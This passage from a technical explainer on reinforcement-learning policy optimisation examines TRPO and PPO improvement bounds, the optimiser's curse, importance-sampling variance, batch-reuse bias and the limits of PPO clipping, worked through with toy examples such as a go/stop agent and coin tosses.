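The squared horizon, 1/(1 − γ)², matters most in practice. With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is about 100 steps. The policies can choose different actions at any of these steps, and this can reduce the reward at any later step, so there are on the order of 100² such pairs of steps. The factor γ/(1 − γ)² is 9,900, which makes the penalty $39{,}600\,A_{\max}\alpha^2$.

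The claimed gain is at most $2\alpha A_{\max}$ per step, or $200\,A_{\max}\alpha$ over the run. With a penalty of this size, the bound can therefore be positive only if α is below about 0.005. This would let the driver raise her probability of taking the side street from 20 per cent to 20.5 per cent. A sharper expression in the proof, just before its last simplification, would allow about twice that increase.

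Schulman and colleagues also state the bound with KL divergence, which is never smaller than the squared TV distance. The penalty is then $4\gamma A_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the largest KL divergence in any state. Pinsker's inequality is sharper and limits the squared TV distance to half the KL divergence. Using it to guarantee that α stays below 0.005 requires a KL limit of about 0.00005.

### Why maximising the bound cannot lower the return

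At the old policy, the surrogate gain and the penalty are both zero, so the lower bound on the true gain is also zero. The old policy is one of the candidates, so the maximum of the bound is at least zero. The true gain is never below the bound, so the policy that maximises the bound cannot have a lower return than the old one.

The optimiser does not have to find the maximum, because any policy with a positive lower bound on improvement improves the true return. The guarantee also holds when states share parameters, because the penalty already covers the damage that sharing can cause in other states.

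The argument holds only if the advantages are exact, the penalty is at least as large as the formula's, and the distance is the maximum over all states. Schulman and colleagues do not analyse errors in the estimated advantages.

### Average distance in place of the maximum

The largest distance over all states is hard to work with, because a batch contains only some of the states. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) derives a bound that penalises the average distance instead. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, prove a bound of the same kind:

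$$\text{true gain} \ge \text{claimed gain} - \frac{2\gamma \bar{A}_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{old}}\big[D_{TV}(s)\big]$$

Here $D_{TV}(s)$ is the TV distance between the two policies in state s, averaged over the states the old policy visits, and $\bar{A}_{\max}$ is the size of the largest expected advantage of the new policy in any state. The proof shows that the distribution of visited states shifts by at most a fixed multiple of this average distance.

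The distance appears only to the first power, but $\bar{A}_{\max}$ also shrinks as the new policy approaches the old one, because it is at most $2\alpha A_{\max}$, as before. Substituting this bound and replacing the average distance with the maximum gives exactly the TRPO penalty.

A batch is enough to estimate the average distance, but not $\bar{A}_{\max}$, which also covers states that the old policy never visits. Achiam and colleagues point out that the penalty would disappear, and the bound would become an equality, if the calculation used the new policy's values instead of the old policy's. But finding those values for every candidate policy takes too much computation, so the bound uses the old policy's values and needs the penalty.

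### The bound for go and stop

The go/stop agent has no discount factor, and at γ = 1 the penalty would be infinite. Qi and colleagues give a version for sequences of at most T actions with a single reward at the end:

$$\text{true gain} \ge \text{claimed gain} - 2 R_{\max}\, T(T-1)\, \alpha^2$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the size of the largest possible reward. The factor T(T − 1) takes the place of the squared horizon. For go and stop, T is 2, the largest reward is 1, and the TV distance is p − p₀ at both points, so the penalty is 4(p − p₀)². From p₀ = 0.1 the lower bound is 0.8(p − 0.1) − 4(p − 0.1)²:

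| New p | Claimed gain | Penalty | Guaranteed gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.016 | 0.0016 | 0.0144 | 0.0156 |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.64 | −0.32 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 3.24 | −2.52 | −0.09 |

The guaranteed gain is largest at p = 0.2, where it is 0.04 and the true gain is 0.07. It falls to zero at p = 0.3, although the true return keeps rising until p = 0.5. The penalty is four times the actual error, which is (p − p₀)². One factor of 2 arises because the derivation allows for further harm in runs that have already ended. The other arises because it allows advantages to differ by as much as 2, although rewards between 0 and 1 let them differ by at most 1.

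Maximising the bound would be a usable algorithm for such a short task. Each round moves p a quarter of the remaining distance to 0.5, so nine rounds from 0.1 bring p to 0.47 and the return to 0.249, and p never overshoots. The clipped surrogate reached about the same return in nine rounds but then overshot.

Qi and colleagues give a second bound, whose penalty is $4R_{\max}$ times the average TV distance summed over the tokens. This penalty is smaller than the first for long answers with large changes, but the bound can never guarantee an improvement. The TV distance is half the average of $|r - 1|$, so the claimed gain is at most $2R_{\max}$ times the same sum, or half the penalty. A smaller step does not help, because the claimed gain and the penalty shrink in proportion. A guarantee needs a penalty that shrinks faster than the claimed gain, as a squared distance does.

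### TRPO's limit on the average KL divergence

Schulman and colleagues did not use the penalty from their theorem in practice, because the steps would have been very small. A smaller penalty would allow longer steps, but they found it hard to choose one that worked reliably. TRPO therefore maximises the surrogate subject to a limit δ on the KL divergence. In all their experiments, most of which used γ = 0.99, they set δ to 0.01, about 200 times the 0.00005 computed above.

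Replacing the penalty with a fixed limit gives up the guarantee, because a penalty shrinks the step as the slope of the surrogate shrinks, while a fixed limit, like clipping, does not. Starting from p₀ = 0.48, a KL limit of 0.01 lets the go/stop agent move to about p = 0.55, where the surrogate rises by 0.0028 but the true return falls by 0.0022. Maximising the lower bound instead would move p by only 0.005 and raise the true return.

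The theorem would also require the limit to hold in every state, which means one constraint per state. Schulman and colleagues call this impractical and limit the average KL divergence over the sampled states instead. Li and colleagues prove that a small average does not guarantee a small maximum. If the two policies have a KL divergence of 1 in one state and agree everywhere else, the average falls towards zero as the old policy visits that state less often, but the maximum remains 1.

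Schulman and colleagues compared limiting the maximum with limiting the average on one problem, balancing a pole on a cart, because it was the only one where they could compute the maximum. The version that limited the maximum learned somewhat more slowly, and they concluded that limiting the average has a similar effect. The policy had only six parameters and the task is easy, so this is weak evidence that the same holds for large networks.

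A weaker assurance survives. Achiam and colleagues prove that if an update maximises the surrogate under an average KL limit δ, the return cannot fall by more than

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\, \bar{A}_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

"Constrained Policy Optimization" presents its bound on the loss from one trust-region update, $\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\bar{A}_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, as showing that TRPO's choice of trust region is principled. Here $\delta$ is the limit on the average KL divergence between the old and new policies, and $\bar{A}_{\max}$ is the largest absolute expected advantage of the new policy in any state. At the usual settings, however, the bound adds nothing to the performance difference identity. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, it allows a loss of $1{,}400\,\bar{A}_{\max}$, while the identity already limits the loss to $\bar{A}_{\max}$ per step, or $100\,\bar{A}_{\max}$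 in total after discounting. With $\gamma = 0.995$, the value used in the paper's experiments, the figures are about 5,600 and 200. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound improves on the identity only for $\delta$ below about 0.00005.

### Answers of thousands of tokens

A reasoning model can write thousands of tokens before it receives a reward, and the classical bound on the surrogate's error grows with the square of that number. Li and colleagues consider an answer of 4,096 tokens, with rewards between 0 and 1 and a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 at each token. The bound is then 4,096 × 4,095 × 0.0001 ≈ 1,677, which is useless because the average reward cannot change by more than 1.

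They derive several tighter bounds, mainly by limiting the state-visit shift in better ways:

| How the bound limits the state-visit shift | Growth with length T | Limit on the error, from KL alone | Limit with TV distances as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up the largest distance at every token | T² | 1,677 | 839 |
| The same, but never above 1 | T | 113.8 | 79.9 |
| Adds up KL divergences, then converts to TV | T^(3/2) | 35.0 | 24.7 |
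| Uses the distance between whole answers | T | 8.2 | 4.1 |

The sum in the top row passes 1, the largest possible TV distance, after about 140 tokens, so capping it at 1 gives a tighter limit beyond that length. Adding up KL divergences also helps. TV distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, so the limit on the shift grows with the square root of the number of tokens.

The last row also assumes that the KL divergence between the old and new distributions of whole answers is only 0.01. If the divergence were 0.0001 at every token, the total would be 0.41 and the same formula would give 52 instead of 8.2. The best figure from KL alone would then be 35.0. The 8.2 therefore applies to an update that leaves the distributions at most tokens almost unchanged.

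The bound of 4.1 is calculated for TV distances of at most 0.005 at any token and 0.05 between whole answers. Li and colleagues describe their guarantees as the first "non-vacuous" ones for long answers, but in this example the bound is more than four times the largest possible gain. Both distances would have to fall by slightly more than half to bring it below 1.

If the total variation distance between whole answers is 0.05 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average reward can change by at most 0.05 in either direction. Even an error limit of 1 is therefore too large to show whether the average reward rose or fell.

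In general, the last row's limit is 4T times the largest per-token TV distance, times the distance between whole answers. It is smaller than the largest possible change in the return only when the per-token distance is below 1/(4T). For 4,096 tokens, that threshold is about 0.00006, roughly 80 times smaller than the 0.005 in the example. Pinsker's inequality guarantees a per-token distance below the threshold if the per-token KL divergence is below about 7 × 10⁻⁹. A KL limit of 0.0001 is more than ten thousand times larger.

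Li and colleagues propose leaving an answer out of training if its KL divergence exceeds a limit at any token. Their check covers only the states in the sampled answers, while the maximum in the bounds is taken over every state that could occur.

### Direction of the risk and size of the step

The actual error may be much smaller than the limit of 1,677, because the derivation takes the worst case at every step and assumes that all the errors have the same sign. In real training, many of them may cancel. Schulman and colleagues report that TRPO "tends to give monotonic improvement" at a KL limit that their theorem does not support. Achiam and colleagues say that their guaranteed update would take "too-small steps in practice", and use a KL limit of 0.01 instead.

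The bounds are more useful for identifying what makes an update risky than for choosing the step size, which has to be found by experiment. Whatever the exact constants, the possible error grows with the square of the policy change and with the length of the task, and a large change in a rarely visited state can matter even when the average change is small.

Recent work on language models still uses the bound in this way. In *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization*, Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026) extend it from TV distance and KL divergence to a wider family of measures, and state that a sufficiently small limit on any of them guarantees improvement. But how small the limit must be depends on the current slope of the surrogate, so for any fixed limit, the go/stop agent will overshoot from some p₀ close enough to 0.5. Cai and colleagues then set the exact constraint aside as too computationally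 demanding for language models, and limit each sampled token instead, as PPO does.

### Dividing the true gain by the claimed gain

Trust-region methods in classical numerical optimisation are older than reinforcement learning. They maximise a simple model of a function within a small region, just as TRPO maximises the surrogate. They then evaluate the function itself at the proposed point and divide the true gain by the predicted gain. A ratio near 1 means the model was accurate, and a negative ratio means the function's value fell.

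Under a common rule, the algorithm rejects the step if the ratio of actual to predicted improvement is zero or negative. It also cuts the size of the region to a quarter if the ratio is below 0.25, and doubles it if the ratio is above 0.75 and the step reached the edge. The algorithm can start with a region of almost any size, because it uses the result of each step to adjust how far the next one can go.

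For the go/stop agent starting from p₀ = 0.1, the ratio of actual to predicted improvement is (0.9 − p)/0.8. It is 0.975 at p = 0.12, 0.5 at p = 0.5, zero at p = 0.9 and −0.125 at p = 1. If the region initially allows any p, the algorithm first tries p = 1, where the surrogate is largest. It rejects that step and cuts the largest allowed step from 0.9 to 0.225. It then tries p = 0.325, where the ratio is 0.72, and accepts. The next step, to 0.55, has a ratio of 0.36 and brings the return to 0.2475. At 0.55 the surrogate decreases as p increases, so the algorithm tries moving back to 0.325. That step has a ratio of −1.25, so the algorithm rejects it and takes a shorter one to 0.494. The return is now 0.24996, and no accepted step has lowered it.

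TRPO also checks each step, with a line search, but it uses only the old batch. It computes the step from approximations to the surrogate and the KL divergence, then shortens it until the surrogate itself improves and the KL limit holds. Schulman and colleagues report that, without this search, occasional large steps caused "a catastrophic degradation of performance". The search catches errors in the two approximations, but not the difference between the surrogate and the true return. For example, the jump from p = 0.1 to p = 1 raises the surrogate by 0.72, so only the KL limit would make the search reject it.

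Measuring the true gain takes one function evaluation in classical problems, but many runs of the new policy in reinforcement learning. The next training batch supplies some of those runs anyway, but if the ratio of true to predicted gain leads the algorithm to reject the update, it has collected that batch with a policy it will not keep.

The number of runs needed also rises steeply as the gain shrinks. For the estimated gain to be at least twice its standard error, the step from p = 0.1 to p = 0.2, which raises the return by 0.07, takes about 180 runs of each policy. The step from p = 0.1 to p = 0.12, which raises the return by 0.0156, takes about 2,900. Detecting the loss of 0.0054 when clipping carries the agent from p = 0.48 to p = 0.576 would take about 51,000.

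Short steps keep the surrogate's error small, but they also make the true gain harder to distinguish from chance. For a language model that solves half of its problems, confirming an improvement of one percentage point takes about 20,000 answers each from the versions before and after the step, if the two sets of answers are independent. Giving both versions the same problems can reduce this number.

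## How a finite batch makes noise look like improvement

The calculations so far used exact advantages and unlimited data, so every gap between the estimated and the true gain came from changes in which states the policy visits. In practice, the optimiser maximises an average over a finite batch, often a few thousand sampled steps. For a policy chosen without looking at the batch, this average is too high on some batches and too low on others, and the errors cancel over many batches. The errors do not cancel when the optimiser chooses the policy with the highest average, because that average may be high partly due to sampling noise.

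### The optimiser's curse

Decision analysts call this problem the optimiser's curse, after Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Suppose three options are all worth 0, and an analyst estimates each one with an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three is 0.85 on average. With ten options, the highest is 1.54 on average.

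Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a one-line proof. Let V be an option's estimated value and μ its true value. Then

$$V_{\text{chosen}} - \mu_{\text{chosen}} \;\ge\; V_{\text{chosen}} - \mu_{\text{best}} \;\ge\; V_{\text{best}} - \mu_{\text{best}}.$$

The left inequality holds because no option is worth more than the best one, and the right inequality holds because no option has a higher estimate than the chosen one. Which option is truly best does not depend on the errors, so the right-hand side averages zero. On average, the chosen option's estimate is therefore either correct or too high.

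The curse is weaker when the options clearly differ. If the three true values lie one standard deviation apart, the average overestimate falls to 0.54. (The 2006 paper gave 0.22, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007 after finding an error in their simulation.) The curse is also weaker when the estimates share their errors, because an error that raises every estimate equally does not affect the choice. Two policies that barely differ get almost the same estimate from the same batch, with almost the same error. Estimation error therefore has little effect on the choice when the optimiser stays close to the old policy, and more when it takes a longer step.

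### Ten coin tosses

Suppose a state has ten actions, and the old policy takes each with probability 0.1. Every action gives a reward of +1 or −1 with equal probability, so every policy has a true return of 0. In one batch of ten samples, each action appears once and five receive +1.

A new policy that puts all its probability on one of the winning actions has a ratio of 1/0.1 = 10 for that action and 0 for the other nine, so its surrogate is (10 × 1)/10 = 1. The old policy's surrogate was 0, so the surrogate rises by 1 while the true return stays the same. At least one action wins in 1,023 batches out of 1,024, so a false improvement like this is almost always possible.

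This example has no later states, so the state-visit shift cannot contribute to the error. The surrogate is correct on average for any policy fixed in advance. The whole error comes from using the same ten tosses both to choose the policy and to score it.

### Payments without any luck

Selection can go wrong even when the rewards contain no noise. Suppose every action gives a reward of exactly 1, and a batch of five contains five different actions, each of which had probability 0.1 under the old policy. A new policy that splits all its probability equally among those five actions gives each a probability of 0.2. Each ratio is then 2, so the estimated return is 2, although no policy can earn more than 1.

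Under the old policy, the new policy's ratio is 2 for half of the actions and 0 for the other half, so it averages 1. By chance, this batch contains only actions with a ratio of 2.

Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, call this propensity overfitting, where the propensity is the probability with which the old policy chose the logged action. They studied systems that learn from logs, such as a website's record of which advertisement it showed and whether the visitor clicked. In their example, a rule has to match each of k inputs to one of k outputs. The best rule has a loss of −2, but a rule that repeats the logged outputs can have an estimated loss of −k or lower. If they add 2 to every loss, so that none is negative, the estimate instead favours rules that avoid the logged outputs.

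Subtracting a baseline reduces the problem. If the critic correctly predicts a reward of 1, every advantage is zero and no change to the policy can raise the surrogate. If it predicts 0.9, every sampled action has an advantage of 0.1, and moving all the probability onto the five sampled actions raises the surrogate from 0.1 to 0.2. If it predicts 1.1, moving all the probability onto the five unsampled actions raises the surrogate from −0.1 to 0. In both cases, an error of 0.1 in the critic produces an illusory improvement of 0.1. GRPO avoids this error when all the answers to a prompt get the same reward, because it subtracts the group's average reward.

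### Dividing by the sum of the ratios

The remedy that Swaminathan and Joachims propose is to divide by the sum of the ratios instead of the number of samples:

$$\frac{\sum_i r_i R_i}{\sum_i r_i}$$

In the example with fixed payments, the self-normalised estimate is 10/10 = 1, the correct return. This estimate is a weighted average of observed rewards, so it always lies within their range. It has a small bias that disappears as the batch grows.

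On one of the four labelling datasets tested, which had 22 possible labels per item, the conventional method produced a rule whose average ratio was 2.8 when all losses were negative and 0.000 when all were positive. The correct average is 1, and self-normalisation brought it to 0.94 in both cases. With positive losses, the conventional rule got an average of 17.3 of the 22 labels wrong, which is worse than guessing, while the self-normalised rule got 2.1 wrong.

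Self-normalisation does not fix the coin-toss problem. Putting all the probability on one winner still gives (10 × 1)/10 = 1, because the error comes from the reward, not the ratios. On the same dataset, Swaminathan and Joachims found that removing a separate penalty on variance raised the error of the self-normalised method from 2.1 to 3.6 labels. In synthetic tests in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025), self-normalisation helped when some ratios were very high, but in other settings it changed little or slightly increased the error.

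With continuous actions, the division can even create an incentive to favour actions outside the data. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) describes a case in which the new policy can move probability beyond the range of actions the old policy took. This shrinks the sum in the denominator, which raises the estimate.

### How many samples the batch is worth

The ratios average 1 under the old policy, so their variance is $\mathbb{E}[r^2] - 1$. The second moment $\mathbb{E}[r^2]$ also gives the effective sample size:

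$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{\mathbb{E}[r^2]}$$

This is roughly the number of samples from the new policy itself that would give an equally precise estimate. For the driver's fifty-fifty policy, $\mathbb{E}[r^2]$ is 0.2 × 2.5² + 0.8 × 0.625² = 1.56, so her ten evenings are equivalent to 6.4 evenings under that policy. For a policy of always taking the side street, they would be equivalent to 2, the number of evenings she actually took it.

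The effective sample size can be estimated from the batch as $(\sum r_i)^2 / \sum r_i^2$. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) recommends this figure as a guard against propensity overfitting, and follows the statistician Art Owen's rule of rejecting any estimate whose effective sample size is below 1 per cent of the actual one. The rule would catch extreme ratios in a large batch, but it would pass the example with fixed payments, where all five ratios equal 2. The formula gives 10²/20 = 5, the maximum for five samples, although the true value is 2.5. The average ratio does reveal the problem, since it is 2 instead of 1, so both figures are worth checking.

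### Why not use the ratio of the whole sequence?

Multiplying all the ratios in a run would remove the state-visit error but increase the variance, because the second moments of independent steps multiply too.

Suppose each step has two equally likely actions, and the new policy takes one of them with probability 0.55. The second moment per step is then only 1.01, and a surrogate with one ratio per step is hardly noisier than before. Over 1,000 independent steps, though, the product's second moment is

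$$1.01^{1000} \approx 21{,}000.$$

A batch of 21,000 runs would give about as much information as one run of the new policy. A typical run would have a weight of about 0.007, so a few very rare runs with enormous weights would have to bring the average up to 1, and most batches contain none of them. To keep half of the effective sample size, the new policy could move from 0.5 to no more than about 0.513.

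*An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (Döring, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) interprets PPO as a response to this problem. PPO drops all but one ratio, clips the one that remains, and uses the old policy's advantages because the new policy's are not available from the old data. Each change introduces a small error into the gradient to make it usable.

### Charging the objective for its variance

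A different response keeps the whole-sequence ratios and penalises policies for which they vary too much. Metelli, Faccio and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling*, call their method POIS. They prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$J(\pi) \ge \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i R_i - R_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}[w^2]}{N}}$$

where $w_i$ is the product of the ratios in run i, $R_i$ is the run's return and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a return. The proof bounds the variance of the estimate by $R_{\max}^2\,\mathbb{E}[w^2]/N$ and then applies Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity exceeds its average by a given amount.

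The penalty in the TRPO theorem looks similar but covers a different error. Metelli and colleagues point out that the theorem contains only exact quantities, so its penalty does not account for sampling noise and would be the same for ten runs or ten million. The POIS penalty is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so a larger batch permits a longer step.

POIS maximises the right-hand side, with an estimate in place of $\mathbb{E}[w^2]$. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, δ = 0.2 made the updates too cautious and values near 1 made the penalty too weak. The best setting was 0.4, which corresponds to a confidence of only 60 per cent. With neural-network policies, POIS scored 4,843 on this task against 4,870 for TRPO, and their scores were also close on three other tasks.

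The theorem's guarantee holds for a policy fixed before the batch arrives, but POIS chooses its policy afterwards. In the coin-toss example, suppose δ = 0.2 and the batch has five winners. Spreading the probability evenly over the winners gives an estimate of 1 and a penalty of 0.89, so the lower bound on the return is 0.11, although the true return is 0. With five or more winners, the best lower bound is always above the true return. This happens in 62 per cent of batches, whereas the bound should fail in at most 20 per cent. The penalty removes most of the false improvement, but some remains because choosing the policy with the best lower bound is still subject to the optimiser's curse.

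### Errors in the estimated advantages

In PPO, the noise enters mostly through the advantages. The driver estimated the side street's advantage of +8 from two evenings. If the time of a single trip has a standard deviation of 10 minutes, the average of two trips has a standard error of about 7 minutes. A side street no faster than her usual average would then look at least 8 minutes better about one time in eight.

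Larger batches reduce this kind of error, but they do not correct consistent errors in the critic. If the critic overestimates the value of the states beyond the side street, the same error affects every evening in the batch, and the surrogate includes time savings from the side street that do not occur.

Details of the estimator can unintentionally shift the balance between luck and critic error. Generalized advantage estimation averages estimates that use one, two, three or more steps of sampled rewards before relying on the critic, with less weight on the longer ones. Near the end of an episode, the longer estimates do not exist, so the longest available one, which is the most exposed to lucky rewards, also receives their weight. Ten steps from the end, with λ = 0.95, it receives 63 per cent of the total weight instead of 3 per cent. Döring and colleagues call this "tail-mass collapse"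 and report that correcting the weights substantially improved learning on Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task in which the final reward matters a great deal.

### Many passes over one batch

Ying, Hao and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the Reuse Bias in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that even after a single small gradient step, the batch overstates the new policy's return on average. The only other notable condition is that the gradient varies from batch to batch.

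A short calculation shows by how much. Let g be the true gradient, ĝ the gradient computed from the batch, and η the step size. The estimate rises by about η|ĝ|², while the true return rises by about η ĝ·g. Averaged over batches,

$$\text{claimed gain} \approx \eta\,\big(|g|^2 + \text{variance of } \hat g\big), \qquad \text{true gain} \approx \eta\,|g|^2.$$

If the variance is nine times |g|², the surrogate gain is on average ten times the true gain. The true gain is still positive on average, so the improvement is usually real but smaller than the surrogate gain, though on an unlucky batch a step along ĝ can lower the true return.

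Further passes over the same batch make this worse because they repeat the same noise. In ten small steps on one batch, the random parts of the gradients all point the same way and add up to ten times the noise of one step. If each step used a fresh batch, they would partly cancel and add up to only about √10, or 3.2, times the noise of one step.

Ying and colleagues also construct environments in which the policy that maximises the estimate has an arbitrarily high estimated return and an arbitrarily low true return. A further bound does not support their conclusion that collecting more runs cannot by itself eliminate the bias, because the bound is only an upper limit and the bias can fall to zero even if the limit does not. With a fixed, finite set of policies and bounded ratios, the bias vanishes as the batch grows. In training, though, the set of policies is effectively unlimited and the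 batch is small.

Reuse has a second cost, which would exist even without noise. Döring and colleagues prove that the error in PPO's gradient grows at most in proportion to the distance from the old policy. The first step on each batch is therefore correct and later steps may be increasingly wrong. For K steps on each of C batches with exact gradients, they show that the smallest squared gradient reached is at most

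$$\frac{2\Delta_0}{\eta C K} + \frac{1}{6}\,\eta^2 (K-1)(2K-1) R^2 G^2,$$

where Δ₀ is the initial distance from the best return, and R and G are constants of the problem. More steps per batch shrink the first term, because the policy travels further for the same data, but the second grows roughly with K². Reuse can pay when the steps are small, and a larger K calls for smaller ones.

Guarantees that also cover noise are much weaker. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) allows each update to depend on all earlier uses of the batch. Its bound uses min(1, S/(4B)), where S is the number of possible runs and B is the number in the batch. Twenty yes-or-no decisions allow about a million different runs, so this term falls below 1 only when the batch contains more than about 262,000 runs.

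Lin, Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Reusing Historical Trajectories in Natural Policy Gradient via Importance Sampling*, account for the dependence that reusing old data creates between rounds. They find that the bias becomes negligible as training continues and that the old data speed up convergence.

Recent experiments are mixed as well. *Reusing Past Samples in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) compared two ways of making the same number of updates, either by taking more passes over the latest batch or by mixing in samples from several recent batches. Extra passes worked as well as mixing at first but became unstable as their number grew, while mixing remained stable. This fits the argument about noise, because the mixed updates draw on more samples, even though some of those samples come from older policies. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that, on a task with a reward only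 at the end, GRPO finished with an error of 4.3 per cent with one pass per batch, 37.6 per cent with two, and 1.1 per cent with sixteen, so more reuse does not always give a worse result.

A batch can also be stale the first time it is used, if the policy has changed since the batch was generated. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), a language model's average accuracy fell for every algorithm tested as the number of updates per round of generated text rose from 4 to 16. Sampling luck may not be the main cause of such failures. In one comparison in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026), runs with different random seeds all collapsed at the same batch. If luck were the main cause, they would probably have collapsed at different batches.

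The form of the ratio also matters. *Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization* (2025) reports largely stable training with 24 updates on one batch. Its weights do not depend on the policy being trained, so the optimiser cannot raise the objective by inflating them.

### Testing the update on a held-out batch

To test directly for selection on noise, one can collect a second batch with the old policy, keep it out of the update, and compute the finished new policy's surrogate gain on it. The new policy does not depend on this batch, so the batch's sampling noise is as likely to lower the estimated gain as to raise it.

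| Update | Gain on the training batch | Average gain on a held-out batch | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses, all probability on one winner | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed payments, all probability on the five sampled actions | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Go/stop agent, from p = 0.1 to p = 1 | 0.72 | 0.72 | −0.09 |

A large drop from the training batch to the held-out batch suggests selection on noise, but a small drop does not show that the policy has improved. The go/stop agent passes this test because the held-out batch also comes from the old policy, which seldom reaches the second point. The agent's training gain assumes a very large batch. With 100 held-out runs, the estimate is 0.72 with a standard error of 0.23. More runs would reduce the standard error but would not correct the estimate.

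Swaminathan and Joachims held out a quarter of their logged data to choose their settings. This suits their problem, in which each decision is separate and a new policy does not change which inputs arrive next. In a task with several steps, the held-out surrogate omits the same ratios as the training surrogate, and restoring them brings back the variance that comes from multiplying ratios across the whole sequence.

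Even for detecting noise, the held-out test can mislead. If the same faulty critic supplies the advantages in both batches, its errors will appear in both, so using the full sampled returns is safer. And if the experimenter tries many step lengths and keeps the one with the best held-out score, that score is no longer an independent check, because the held-out batch was used to choose the step length.

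## What clipping limits and what it leaves open

Clipping limits how much improvement PPO can report from one batch, whatever the source of the error. Take a single sample with estimated advantage A. At the old policy its ratio is 1, so it contributes A to the surrogate. As the policy changes, the clipped ratio stays between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and the minimum in the formula can only lower the result. The sample's contribution therefore rises by at most ε|A|:

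$$\min\big(rA,\ \text{clip}(r,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big) - A \;\le\; \varepsilon\,|A|$$

Averaging over the batch gives a cap on the claimed gain:

$$\text{claimed gain} \;\le\; \varepsilon \times \text{mean of } |A|$$

At the church, the mean absolute advantage is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.2 minutes. With ε = 0.2, the cap is 0.2 × 3.2 = 0.64 minutes, which is where the clipped surrogate went flat. If training rescales the advantages to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the mean absolute advantage is at most 1, so the cap is at most 0.2.

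Clipping caps the reported improvement but not how far the policy can move. In the coin-toss example, with ten actions and five winners, the unclipped surrogate could rise by 1 although no policy was better than any other. The clipped surrogate can rise by only 0.2. It reaches this maximum once every winner has a probability of at least 0.12 and every loser at most 0.08. The clipped surrogate gives the same score to a policy that stops there, having moved a tenth of the probability, and to one that puts everything on the five winners, having moved half.

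### A lower bound on the wrong quantity

The introduction to the PPO paper says that clipped ratios give "a pessimistic estimate (i.e., lower bound) of the performance of the policy". Schulman and colleagues later make a narrower claim, that the clipped objective is a lower bound on the unclipped surrogate. Only the narrower claim is true in general. The unclipped surrogate omits the change in how often the policy visits each state, so even a value below it can exceed the return. The TRPO theorem obtains a real lower bound on the return by subtracting a penalty large enough to cover this omission. Clipping subtracts nothing while the ratios stay inside the interval, which is why the go/stop agent could overshoot from p = 0.48 with a positive clipped gain.

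If a task has only one decision, the new policy cannot change which states come next. With exact advantages and unlimited data, the unclipped surrogate then equals the true gain, and the clipped surrogate really is a lower bound on it. In longer tasks it can be too high or much too low. The table shows the go/stop agent starting from p = 0.1, again with exact advantages and unlimited data:

| New p | Unclipped gain | Clipped gain | Clipped gain without the minimum | True gain |
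|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.0156 |
| 0.28 | 0.144 | 0.0144 | 0.0288 | 0.1116 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | −0.0076 | 0.0288 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.72 | −0.0576 | 0.0288 | −0.09 |

The clipped surrogate shows a small loss at p = 0.5, the best policy available to this agent. At p = 1 it shows a loss smaller than the true loss, so the surrogate is not a lower bound on the true gain.

The table also shows why the formula takes a minimum. At p = 1, the probability of going at the second point has risen tenfold, and going there has an advantage of −0.9, so the unclipped product is −9. Clipping the ratio to 1.2 would shrink this to −1.08, but the minimum keeps the −9. Without the minimum, every p from 0.28 to 1 would tie for the best score, including p = 1, which never earns anything.

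The minimum also keeps the gradient of a sample whose ratio has moved in the harmful direction. In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) left out the minimum and found that the method performed extremely badly.

### Three actions and one sample

The minimum guards against harmful probability changes only for actions that appear in the batch. Suppose a one-step problem has three actions with rewards 1, −2 and 1, and the old policy chooses each with equal probability. The old policy's expected return is 0, so each action's advantage equals its reward. The batch contains one sample, of the first action, and its advantage is known exactly.

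The clipped surrogate depends only on the probability of the first action. It reaches its maximum gain of 0.2 when that probability rises from 1/3 to 0.4, and the rest of the policy makes no difference:

| New policy | Claimed gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| (0.4, 0.6, 0) | +0.2 | −0.8 |
| (0.4, 0, 0.6) | +0.2 | +1 |
| (1, 0, 0) | +0.2 | +1 |

The second policy gets the highest score that clipping allows, but its improvement is illusory. Its sampled ratio is exactly 1.2, so clipping does not change the objective, and the gain is 0.2 with or without it. If the batch had contained all three actions equally often, the clipped surrogate would have correctly shown the loss of 0.8.

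Optimisation would not necessarily lead to the second policy. If this state had its own score for each action, raising the first action's score would lower the other two probabilities equally and lead to (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), a real improvement. But a network shares its weights between states, so samples from other states can shift probability from the third action to the second without affecting this sample's term.

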